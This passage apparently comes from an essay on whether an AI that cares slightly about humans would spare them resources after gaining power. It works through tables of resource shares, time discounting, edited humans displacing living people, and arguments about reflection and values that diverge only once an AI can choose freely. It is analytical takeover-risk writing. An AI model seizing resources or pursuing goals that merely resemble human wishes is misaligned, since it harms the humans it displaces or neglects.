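where f describes how value grows with resources. With *w* at one millionth, the best share depends on f.

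| How value grows with resources | Best share for humans |
|---|---|
| Linearly: f(*x*) = *x* | Nothing |
| With the square root: f(*x*) = √*x* | About one trillionth |
| Logarithmically: f(*x*) = ln *x* | One millionth |

In the linear case, every unit of resources does almost a million times more good elsewhere, so the AI never gives humans any. In the logarithmic case, the first units for humans are so valuable that the AI always provides some. Christiano avoided this problem by defining kindness as the share of resources the AI gives humans. But if a concern survives reflection, that only means the AI still gives it some weight, and we need a further assumption to work out what share humans would get.

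Humans might also need only a fixed amount of resources. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If the AI valued the survival of humanity as a single good with a weight of one millionth, it would leave the Earth its sunlight even if its other goals were linear in resources, because it would value humanity's survival about 2,000 times as much as that sunlight. Having to wait in order to spare humans could reverse this. An AI that valued results 1% less for each year it had to wait would lose about 0.08% of its total value by waiting a month, which is over 800 times the weight it gives to humans.

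Even if an AI reserves a millionth of its resources for its concern for humans, living people may receive none of it. If the AI spends that share on whatever best satisfies the concern, and counts an edited human as 1% better than an existing one for the same resources, it will spend the whole share on edited humans. Human treatment of animals is also discouraging. One participant in the discussion pointed out that people spend some money on protecting animals and far more on eating them.

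### The pessimistic inference

The argument that a slight concern would almost certainly fail needs premises of its own:

1. Long reflection changes or removes weak concerns.
2. An AI would reflect much further than humans do.
3. Hardly any of the forms that a changed concern could take would protect living people.

The first premise goes beyond the human evidence, which includes people who kept a concern through decades of reflection as well as people who lost one. The premise also needs a reason why a reflecting mind would simplify its values, since consistency alone doesn't require that. Habryka reasoned instead that the concepts would change unpredictably and that different minds would reach different conclusions. But greater unpredictability makes it harder to be sure that almost every outcome is bad for people.

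An AI need not reflect for as long as it can. In Stroganov's experiment, both Claude models declared themselves finished in every run, usually after a few versions, while GPT-4o did so in only one of its nine runs. The models were deciding whether a prompt needed more work, a much smaller matter than whether to rethink what they care about. But an AI that valued its present concerns would have a reason to stop before reflection changed them.

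The third premise relies on there being many ways to misread what people want, but that doesn't make misreading likely. A neighbour who agrees to water someone's plants could flood the house or use seawater, but almost never does. Soares and Yudkowsky would answer that the neighbour and the owner share an enormous background of values, which people forget because it is always there.

Language models have learned much of this background from human writing, but they apply it unevenly. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgments of what people want, such as how much someone would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel. No single set of preferences could reproduce a model's answers. A more capable AI would probably make fewer such mistakes, and it could ask people what they want.

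Soares conceded that an AI could work out what people mean by helping them, but he questioned whether it would care about that or about something that only resembles it. The two could lead to the same behaviour in every training situation and differ only once the AI had the power to choose from many more options.
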